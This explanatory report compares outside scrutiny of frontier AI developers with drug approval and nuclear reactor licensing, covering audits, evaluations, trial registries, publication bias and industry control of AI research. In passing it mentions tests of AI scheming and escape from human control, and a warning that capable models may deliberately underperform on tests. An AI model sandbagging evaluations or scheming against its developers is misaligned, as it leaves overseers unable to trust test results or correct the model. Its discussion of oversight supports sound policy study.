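# Why frontier AI research lacks the outside scrutiny applied to medicine and nuclear engineering

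## What counts as outside scrutiny

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and these companies mostly decide for themselves what to test, what to publish and when to release. Makers of medicines and nuclear reactors have much less freedom, because outside regulators license their products, inspect their plants and require them to report accidents.

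Outside scrutiny is any check on a developer's work by people the developer does not employ or control. A company can truthfully announce that independent experts tested its model whether those experts spent an afternoon with the public chatbot or three months with the company's internal records. How informative the announcement is depends on who did the testing, what they examined, who gave them permission, and what would have happened if the results had been bad.

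### From training to release

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as "frontier" if its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The developer is the company that trains such a model or greatly extends its abilities. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model is not a developer, since it has little control over what the model can do.

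The developer first trains a neural network on a very large amount of text and other data, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that material well. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and usually adds safeguards around it, such as filters that block certain questions or answers. One model therefore exists in several versions, and engineers can still run it with most of the refusals and filters removed.

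Internal testing follows training or overlaps with it. Staff measure what the model can do and compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. By then, employees may already be using the model to write code or run experiments. A developer can keep a model at this stage, called internal deployment, and never sell it. Release to customers usually comes with a system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests and known risks. The developer keeps changing the model and the software around it after release, so Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct assessment can become misleading within days or weeks.

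Outsiders normally don't observe a model's training and see the model only near the end of its development. Before release, some developers give chosen testers access to a nearly finished model. By May 2026, the US government's testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. After release, anyone with an account can type in questions and read the answers (black-box access). Most outside assessment relies on this access and on what the developer has published.

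Very few outside reviews have covered AI companies' internal use of their own models. One exception is the Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study that METR's *Why donate?* lists among the group's main projects. The study assessed the risk from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The lack of such reviews matters because a developer might keep its most dangerous model in-house, or offer a few customers a version with fewer guardrails, and testing the public product would not reveal either.

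### The main bodies

METR is a California nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks without help and whether they could escape human control. METR states that it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free model time. Apollo Research, in London, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend.

Two government bodies test models by agreement with developers. The larger is the UK AI Security Institute, and the other is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements with five developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms. CAISI has a new name,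 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head, and its $10 million budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials also said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that wants outside audits of frontier AI to become effective and universal, according to *The Launch of AVERI* by its co-founder Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Fathom, another US nonprofit, promotes independent verification organizations, licensed private bodies that would check developers under public supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, so some of the people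 who might one day carry out or organize audits are also helping to define them.

### Eight kinds of scrutiny

| Kind | Who looks | At what | With whose permission | If the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Researchers whom a journal or conference picks | A manuscript | The authors', who choose to submit it | The journal rejects the paper or asks for changes; the model stays on sale |
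| Disclosure | The public or a regulator | The developer's own account of its work | The developer's, unless a law compels it | Critics object; a regulator can act only if it has the power |
| Researcher access | Academics and independent testers | The model, from the public product to its internals | The developer's | The researchers publish; the developer decides whether to fix anything |
| Evaluation | Company staff or outside testers | What the model can do or tends to do | The developer's, for anything not public | Usually a private report, and a fix if the developer agrees |
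| Verification | An outsider with the relevant evidence | Whether one particular claim is true | The developer's, where the evidence is private | The claim fails; any penalty depends on contract or law |
| Audit | A qualified outside body | The developer's claims and practices, against standards, using non-public information | The developer's, unless a law requires the audit | An adverse report, on which directors, customers, insurers or regulators may act |
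| Incident reporting | A regulator or a shared reporting body | Something that has already gone wrong | The developer's, unless a law compels the report | An investigation, a repair, a warning to others |
| Approval before release | A public authority | Evidence from the developer, sometimes the authority's own tests | The developer needs the authority's permission | The product stays off the market |

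People most often confuse evaluation, verification and audit. An evaluation measures something, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes. Verification confirms or refutes a developer's claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit does both and also examines the company, including who approved a release and who can copy the model's weights. Audits vary widely in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels to show how much confidence each one deserves. Unlike the other two, evaluation doesn't require an outsider, and developers constantly evaluate their own models.

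Nearly all scrutiny of frontier AI currently depends on the developer's consent. Developers grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Governments can also obstruct access. During 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the UK institute new models before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), relaying a report in the Telegraph, says the administration has since reversed that request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute's work on American models thus depends on the goodwill of the developers and the US government, neither of which answers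 to the British public.

The consequences of an unfavorable finding vary just as much. NIST (2025) reported that after CAISI and the UK institute found security problems in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies described specific improvements they had made in response. This voluntary testing worked because the companies chose to act. The US government intervened more forcefully in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the government issued a directive citing national security and a disputed flaw in the model's safeguards, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI. Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. Neither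 step was pre-release approval in the usual sense of a standing rule that nobody may sell or use a product until an authority permits it.

### One claim, tested eight ways

Suppose a developer announces, "Our model cannot help a novice make a pathogen." This example is invented, but a release decision could depend on such a claim, and its meaning is ambiguous. It could refer to the model with or without its safeguards. "Help" could mean any help at all, or only help beyond what a search engine and a textbook already give. "Cannot" rules out every case, so a single success would disprove the claim, but no number of failed attempts could fully prove it.

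With disclosure alone, a reader of the system card learns that the developer makes the claim and perhaps which tests it ran. This is useful because critics can examine the reasoning and hold the company to its words later. But they cannot tell whether the tests went as described, or whether the company left out a test with less favorable results. The card is also likely to contain little detail on biology, because developers already withhold details of how they think an attacker might use a model to build biological weapons. They have a good reason, since the details could help the attacker, but the public sees little of the evidence behind the developer's conclusion.

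If the developer wrote up the study, peer review would help check its design. Referees could ask whether enough novices took part, whether a comparison group worked without the model, and whether the tasks resembled real laboratory work. But referees judge the manuscript and seldom rerun the experiment, and by the time the paper appeared, customers might be using a different model.

A biologist with an ordinary account could try to get the model to help. If she succeeds, she has shown that the claim is false, at least for the product on sale, without needing any confidential files. If the model refuses, she learns much less, because it may lack the knowledge or a filter may have blocked the answer that time. The company may also close her account for trying. Researchers with deeper access can do better, but only under conditions the developer sets.

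Serious evaluations of dangerous abilities use a version of the model with few or no safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, according to NIST. An evaluator could then randomly assign novices to work either with the model or with the internet alone, give both groups harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous steps, and compare the results. If the group with the model did clearly better, that would be strong evidence against the claim about the underlying model. The developer could still reply that its safeguards prevent the harm, but testing that separate claim would require skilled people to try to break the safeguards.

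If the two groups did equally well, the result would support the claim, but only for those novices, those tasks and that amount of time. The harmless stand-ins might also be poor guides to the real thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want "notoriously difficult" to construct. Brundage and colleagues warn that more capable systems may deliberately underperform on tests. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, so a finding about pathogens might reach only the developer and the government.

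Verification would check a narrower claim. Suppose the system card reports that sixty novices took part and the model gave them no advantage. With access to the records, a verifier could confirm the number, recompute the comparison and check that the model in the trial was the one that went on sale. It would be much harder to show that there was no second trial with worse results, because that requires proving that the company has handed over everything relevant. Even if the report is accurate, the experiment itself may be weak.

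An auditor would also ask whether the company's safety framework called for this trial and whether managers respected the result. Other questions would be which employees can use the version without safeguards and how well the company protects the weights, since a thief could run the model with no filters. The auditor might well conclude that the developer had no adequate basis for its claim without showing the claim to be false. An audit also could not prove that the model cannot do something. At most, the auditor could judge, with a stated degree of confidence, that the evidence supports the claim for the model as it stood at the time.

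Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong. It might reveal a user who got partway, or a trick spreading online for defeating the filters, and the developer could then correct the claim and the model. A long period without reports would be poor evidence that the claim was true. The developer can only report attempts it notices, a novice who succeeded would have strong reasons to hide it, and the first unmistakable incident involving a pathogen could be an outbreak.

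Requiring approval before release changes who must be convinced and when, but it produces no new evidence unless the authority runs its own tests. The authority would have to define "cannot help a novice" in measurable terms, say what proof it would accept, and keep the model off the market until it had that proof. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 falls well short of this. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that developers who choose to take part give the government up to 30 days with certain models before the first release to "trusted partners", which include operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The threshold concerns hacking ability, so skill in biology would not by itself bring a model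 under the order. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even a strict rule would not cover a model that the developer kept for its own staff if the rule applied only at release.

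## How medicines and nuclear reactors are checked

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine, and a utility needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor. Both agencies get involved years before they decide whether to grant approval, and they keep monitoring the medicine or reactor for as long as it is in use. Researchers have had decades to find out where these checks work and fail.

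### The disasters behind drug law

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new drug without testing whether it was poisonous. In 1937 one firm dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a sweet but toxic solvent and sold the mixture as an elixir. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The outcry, which Javorsky describes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, led Congress to pass the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act a year later. The act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But the drug could go on sale if the agency did not object within a limited time, at first 60 days.

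In 1960 Frances Kelsey, in her first month as an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide. Companies were already selling the drug in dozens of countries as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness. Kelsey knew of reports of nerve damage in long-term users and thought the evidence of safety inadequate. She withheld approval despite dozens of visits from the American licensee. In 1961 reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe. Thalidomide harmed at least 10,000 children, many of them born without arms or legs.

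The law put the burden of proof on the company, so Kelsey did not have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous. But the law also let companies hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use without asking the FDA, and the licensee had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors. A small number of American children were among the victims. Congress amended the law in 1962. Since then, companies have had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people, and get the agency's explicit approval before selling it. The amendments also made companies prove through well-controlled studies that their drugs work, obtain informed consent from trial participants, and report side effects.

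### One drug, step by step

Suppose a company has a compound that might treat depression. After testing it in animals, the company sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the compound, and a protocol for the first human trial. The protocol specifies in advance who can take part, what doses they get, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyze it. The FDA has 30 days to object, and it can halt the trial later if something goes wrong.

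An ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board, must also approve the trial. It has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The board weighs the risks to participants and reads the consent form they will sign. Its approval doesn't guarantee that participants will understand what they are joining. In 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a company that had not told its trial participants enough, according to *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent failure*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

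In phase 1 of human testing, researchers usually give a new drug to 20 to 80 people to find a safe dose. In phase 2 they test it on up to several hundred patients, and in phase 3 on several hundred to several thousand. In the trials that count most toward approval, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which.

A drug company must enter its phase 2 and phase 3 trials in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must also report summary results within 12 months after researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives both deadlines. The registry entry states the main outcome in advance, for example the change in a depression score after eight weeks. Without this commitment,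 a company could measure many outcomes and report whichever came out best. If researchers make twenty independent comparisons of a useless drug with a placebo, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold is about 64%.

More than 500,000 studies were on the registry in July 2024, but the legal requirements for registration do not apply to most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Phase 1 drug trials and studies that only observe patients are exempt, for example.

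Some trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians from outside the company. During the trial, only its members can see how patients on the drug are doing compared with those on the placebo. They can recommend stopping early if the drug is doing harm, or if it is working so well that withholding it would be wrong. But the company usually appoints and pays them, and it can reject their advice. US rules require such a committee only for certain emergency research, and many short antidepressant trials don't have one.

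When the trials are over, the company applies for approval and hands over the data, including records on individual patients. FDA statisticians run their own analyses, and reviewers judge each trial on the outcome named in its protocol. Inspectors visit clinics to compare patients' files with the submitted data, and they also visit the factory. The FDA has said it will also use its inspections of research sites to look for unreported trials, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*.

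The FDA traditionally expected two convincing trials, though the law lets it accept one with supporting evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 through 2024 and found that the number of studies supporting each approval had fallen steadily. From 2017 on, the most common number was one. Patients may get new treatments sooner as a result, but the agency knows less about each drug when it goes on sale.

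### Harms too rare for a trial

Even a large trial can miss a serious side effect. Suppose 3,000 patients take the new antidepressant and none of them suffers liver failure. If the drug causes liver failure in a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no case among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 3,000 patients, 3/*n* is 1 in 1,000, so a drug that causes liver failure at that rate would still produce no cases in about one of every twenty such trials.

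Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged doctors to remember this "rule of three" whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. Even if a trial of 3,000 people finds no liver failure, the antidepressant could still cause 2,000 cases if two million people take it.

The figure of 3,000 is realistic. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, counted 13,747 patients in 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, or about 3,400 per drug. Many of these patients took a placebo or an older medicine for comparison. Such trials usually last weeks, while patients may take an antidepressant for years. Researchers can also record a harm under the wrong label. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes antidepressant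 trials in which researchers recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts as "emotional lability" or treatment failure.

The FDA therefore still monitors drugs after approval. The company must tell the agency within 15 days of learning about a serious and unexpected side effect. Doctors and patients can send in reports too, though many never do, and the agency searches insurance and hospital records for patterns. The reports are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug or how many would have fallen ill anyway. The FDA can respond by adding a warning to the label, ordering a new study or taking steps to remove the drug from sale.

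Those follow-up studies often run late. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, analyzed the agency's data and found hundreds behind schedule. RAPS's *Study*, a report on research in *JAMA Network Open*, gives a more favorable result. For nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined, companies had completed the studies required at approval, and they had made most of the results public. Both findings can be true, since a company can finish a study years after it was due, while patients keep taking the drug.

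### The trials that journals left out

Turner and his colleagues were updating work they had begun with the older antidepressants. In the original study, which has the same title, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients and then searched the medical journals for matching articles. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review, gives the counts:

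| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's verdict | Published as a success despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the published articles would have seen 48 apparent successes in 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA's reviewers had seen 38 in 74, or 51%. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of trials did. The distortion varied from drug to drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) was published, but 60% of the trials of sertraline (Zoloft) were not.

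Peer review could not have prevented most of this, because referees had no manuscript to judge for 22 of the unsuccessful trials. When a company wrote up a disappointing trial, the referees often did not have the protocol, so they could not tell that the article led with a different result from the one the company had promised to measure. Some published analyses also omitted patients who had dropped out, though regulators require an analysis that includes them. Those patients may have left because the drug was making them ill or not helping.

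The FDA saw more because it receives protocols before trials begin and because a company seeking approval must report the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials. The agency therefore has less reason than someone verifying an AI developer's claims to wonder whether worse results were left out.

FDA reviewers knew about the failed antidepressant trials and approved the drugs anyway. Those decisions may have been reasonable, because antidepressant trials often fail even when the drug has some effect, and the combined FDA data still favored the drugs over placebo. But many doctors and patients relied on the journals, which overstated the benefit.

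Reporting has since improved. Journals had accurately reported 11% of the older drugs' trials that the FDA did not consider positive, compared with 47% (7 of 15) for the four newer drugs. They also exaggerated the newer drugs' effects half as much, and not at all when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registering and reporting trials played a major part, though lawsuits and bad publicity may account for some of the change.

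The problem could still be severe, as with vilazodone, which the FDA approved in 2011. The agency had seven trials, two of them positive, and only those two appeared in journals. With desvenlafaxine, another of the newer drugs, the company combined two unsuccessful trials in a single article and handled dropouts differently from the method specified for the main analysis. The combined result was statistically significant, and readers did not learn until the fifth page of the results section that neither trial had succeeded alone.

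All six unpublished trials of the newer drugs lack a registry number in the researchers' list, while all 22 trials with a number reached a journal in some form. This is consistent with the idea that public registration makes it harder to leave a trial unpublished, but the unregistered trials may also be older, from a time when companies published less. Registration also can't help if nobody compares the entry with the article. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined phase 3 trials in leading journals from 2016 and 2017 and found that, in 74% of them, at least one result differed between the registry and the article. Some of the discrepancies may have been trivial, but referees could have checked for them online.

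### Results reported late or never

In 2007, Congress tried to deal with missing results by requiring the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, whether or not a journal published them. The government took almost a decade to settle which trials the law covered. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019.

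Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these trials, or 40.9%. Including late reports, 63.8% had posted results, and the remaining 1,523 trials had posted none. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018. The researchers checked only the registry, so some of the missing results may have appeared in journals, but the law requires a registry report either way.

Companies' odds of reporting trial results on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. The US government had the worst record, reporting results on time for 31.4% of the trials it sponsored. Sponsors with many registered trials reported on time far more often than those with few, which suggests that some results are missing because of poor organization rather than a wish to hide failure.

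According to the newest official figure, from the FDA (2026), 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. This is somewhat better than the figure from DeVito and colleagues, but the FDA chose its trials differently, so comparing the two doesn't reliably measure progress. In March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily.

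The FDA could also have imposed fines, which the law allows at more than $10,000 a day for each trial. Turner and colleagues (2022) cited an estimate that the government had left over $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. The Center Square, a news service, found that the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, but had not imposed any fines. The formal notices seem to have some effect, since six of the eight entries on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list also show a later response letter. The agency sent two more notices in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

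Companies report trial results more reliably when they want the agency to approve a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at the trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the 2007 law applied, 10% of those trials had results on the registry. Afterward all 41 did, mostly within 30 days of the drug's approval. The sample is small and covers only trials that supported an approval, so we can learn little from it about abandoned drugs. Still, it contrasts sharply with the thousands of overdue trials that DeVito and colleagues counted under the same law.

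### One reactor, step by step

It isn't feasible to test the safety of a reactor design by building 3,000 reactors and counting the meltdowns. Lawsuits can't be relied on to keep operators careful either, because a severe accident could cost more than any operator could pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability to the insurance available to the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that this cap limits what victims can collect without limiting the damage.

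An applicant for a reactor license has to argue in writing that the plant would be safe. Its safety analysis report describes the site, the design and how the plant would respond to a list of accidents. For example, if the largest pipe carrying cooling water suddenly broke, the applicant must show by calculation that the emergency cooling system would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius), since hotter tubes could become brittle and shatter.

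Engineers also estimate how likely a meltdown is. They start with a fault, list the safety systems that would then have to work, and multiply the fault's frequency by each system's chance of failing. As an invented example, suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail one time in 1,000, and the last means of cooling fails one time in 10. Core damage by this route would then occur about once in 200,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies for all the routes, and the NRC compares the total with a benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

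Experience alone could hardly confirm such a number. By the rule of three, that would take 30,000 years of reactor operation without core damage, and the world's power reactors have run for a combined total of only about 20,000, with several meltdowns. The multiplication is also valid only if the failures are independent, or if the engineers allow for the ways one event can cause several failures. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators.

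Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spend years questioning an applicant for a reactor license and then write their own safety evaluation. A standing committee of outside experts reviews the case, and members of the public can challenge it before a licensing board. For Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, the utility applied in 2008, and the commissioners voted four to one in February 2012 to approve a license to build and operate the reactor. The chairman dissented because he wanted a binding commitment to make the safety changes found necessary after the Fukushima accident. The reactor then had to pass several hundred inspections and tests before the utility could load fuel. The NRC gave permission to do so in August 2022, about a year before the reactor entered commercial service. Now that the plant is running, the utility still needs new approval for significant changes to it.

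The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They have offices on the site and can go almost anywhere without notice, watch the control room, and read maintenance records. The commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, to reduce the risk of inspectors becoming too friendly with the staff.

Operators must also report problems to the NRC by set deadlines. They have one hour after declaring an emergency, and four or eight hours after less serious events, such as an unplanned automatic shutdown or the loss of an important safety function. They usually submit a written account of the causes within 60 days. The NRC publishes both, so other operators can check whether their own plants have the same weakness. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's regulations in May 2025, so some of these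 deadlines and staffing levels may change.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Critics complained that promoting it weakened the commission's regulation. At hearings on emergency cooling in the early 1970s, some of the commission's own experts voiced doubts that their superiors had played down. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and a separate body took over research and development.

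Separation did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room led the operators to think, wrongly, that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and little radiation escaped.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. It found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry had concentrated on large equipment failures, such as a large broken pipe, and had paid too little attention to small faults and to the operators. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors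 urged it to send out clearer instructions, but none reached the Three Mile Island operators before the accident.

The Kemeny Commission called for major changes at the NRC and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Within months the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each American plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching people work and then grades the plant. Unlike a journal's peer reviewers, these reviewers see the work itself. INPO keeps the grades confidential so that staff will speak openly, so the plant's neighbors never learn them. The utility's chief executive does receive the grade, and a bad one can raise the plant's insurance premiums.

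Private pressure has worked best when the regulator backed it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry group, had criticized the plant repeatedly, with too little effect. After the shutdown it sent the utility's board a scathing assessment of the management, and the top executives soon left.

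Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, most of them American. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, and checking a company's claims is expensive or requires sensitive information. In civil aviation, for example, public bodies are heavily involved in writing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio equipment, private auditors supervised by the government collect and judge the evidence. The study does not measure how well the audits are done.

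After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators around the world set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international counterpart to INPO that also sends confidential review teams. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member. Japan had licensing and inspections too, but Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that its system encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted while the paperwork was in order. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement that Congress had ended in the United States in 1974. Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012, the year after the Fukushima meltdowns.

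## Why frontier AI developed without these checks

Five explanations for the gap come up repeatedly: companies took over the research, their products never went through scientific review, no law required them to get permission, no disaster forced governments to act, and governments lacked expertise or feared falling behind a rival. All five could be true at once, but some have much better evidence than others.

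### Research moved into companies

Until the early 2000s, universities and companies had fairly equal shares of AI research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in a study in *Science* that industry has since come to dominate the field. MIT Sloan summarized the study in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
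| Papers at leading AI conferences with an author from industry | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on benchmarks that came from industry, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Models improve with more computing power and more data, and companies could afford far more of both. By 2021 industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. American government agencies outside defense set aside $1.5 billion for AI that year, the same amount Google's parent company had spent on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2019.

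Industry still builds most of the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities built five together, and a university built one alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 between them. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, using criteria such as advances in the state of the art or high citation counts. The list therefore roughly covers the leading models, but it is not a census of all AI models.

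It is less clear that universities are still losing talent. According to the online summary of Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in academia, not industry. If that continues, universities will have more people able to examine frontier models, but not the machines to build them.

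Company ownership can't explain the whole gap, because drug companies also own their products and pay for most of the trials. But companies fund only about half of medical research, and public or nonprofit bodies fund the other half. A university can afford to look for new drug targets and leave the expensive trials to industry. Thompson told MIT Sloan that AI work is harder to divide up, since each new version of ChatGPT builds on the entire existing model. He added that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model to compare it with, which takes resources that few academics have. The shift to industry therefore explains quite well why so few outsiders could check the work on their own, but not why governments didn't make companies let them in.

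### Private money and public filings

A company listed on an American stock exchange must publish audited accounts every year, report each quarter and promptly announce certain important events. If it misleads investors, they can sue. A private company can avoid most of this as long as it doesn't have too many shareholders.

Congress raised that limit in the JOBS Act of 2012, from 500 shareholders of record to as many as 2,000, and also made it easier to raise private capital. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that these changes let OpenAI and Anthropic collect vast sums without public filings. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it applied to sell shares to the public, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

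However, Microsoft and the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Facebook have been publicly traded for years. If stock-market rules produced useful information about AI safety, these companies should have been far more open than OpenAI and Anthropic. Strauss and O'Reilly themselves complain that listed companies disclose "only platitudes" about AI.

Anthropic's stock market listing in the autumn of 2026 provided a better test, because the same company moved from one set of rules to the other. On October 26, it filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public sale of shares. Trading began on November 19, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, had listed in June. That same month, OpenAI submitted confidential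 preliminary paperwork for its own listing, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported.

Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). About 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words deal with risk, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that harms to other people appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills through using it. Chakravorti, a business school dean, compared the filing with a register of AI harms he had compiled, so he had an interest in finding omissions. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and read the filing closely, thought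 Anthropic played down the danger and treated controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem in order to sound like a normal company.

Securities law requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and the regulator checks the disclosure, not the product. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster whose victims could never collect damages, most of the loss would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies report AI incidents, including major outages and significant changes to safety guardrails. Outsiders would learn more, but disclosure would still depend on what matters to investors. Private funding kept the accounts of two leading developers out of public view, but it probably had little to do with the lack of safety checks.

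### Peer review and replication do not reach the product

Researchers at AI companies publish plenty of papers, and referees review many of them, but the companies' main products get no such review. The developer chooses which results to include in a system card, and nobody referees the card before the developer posts it.

One well-known model did go through peer review. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and published a paper about it in *Nature* that September, after referees had asked for more detail on its training data and safety. So a journal can review a leading model if the developer cooperates. But the review took months, and people worldwide were using the model during that time.

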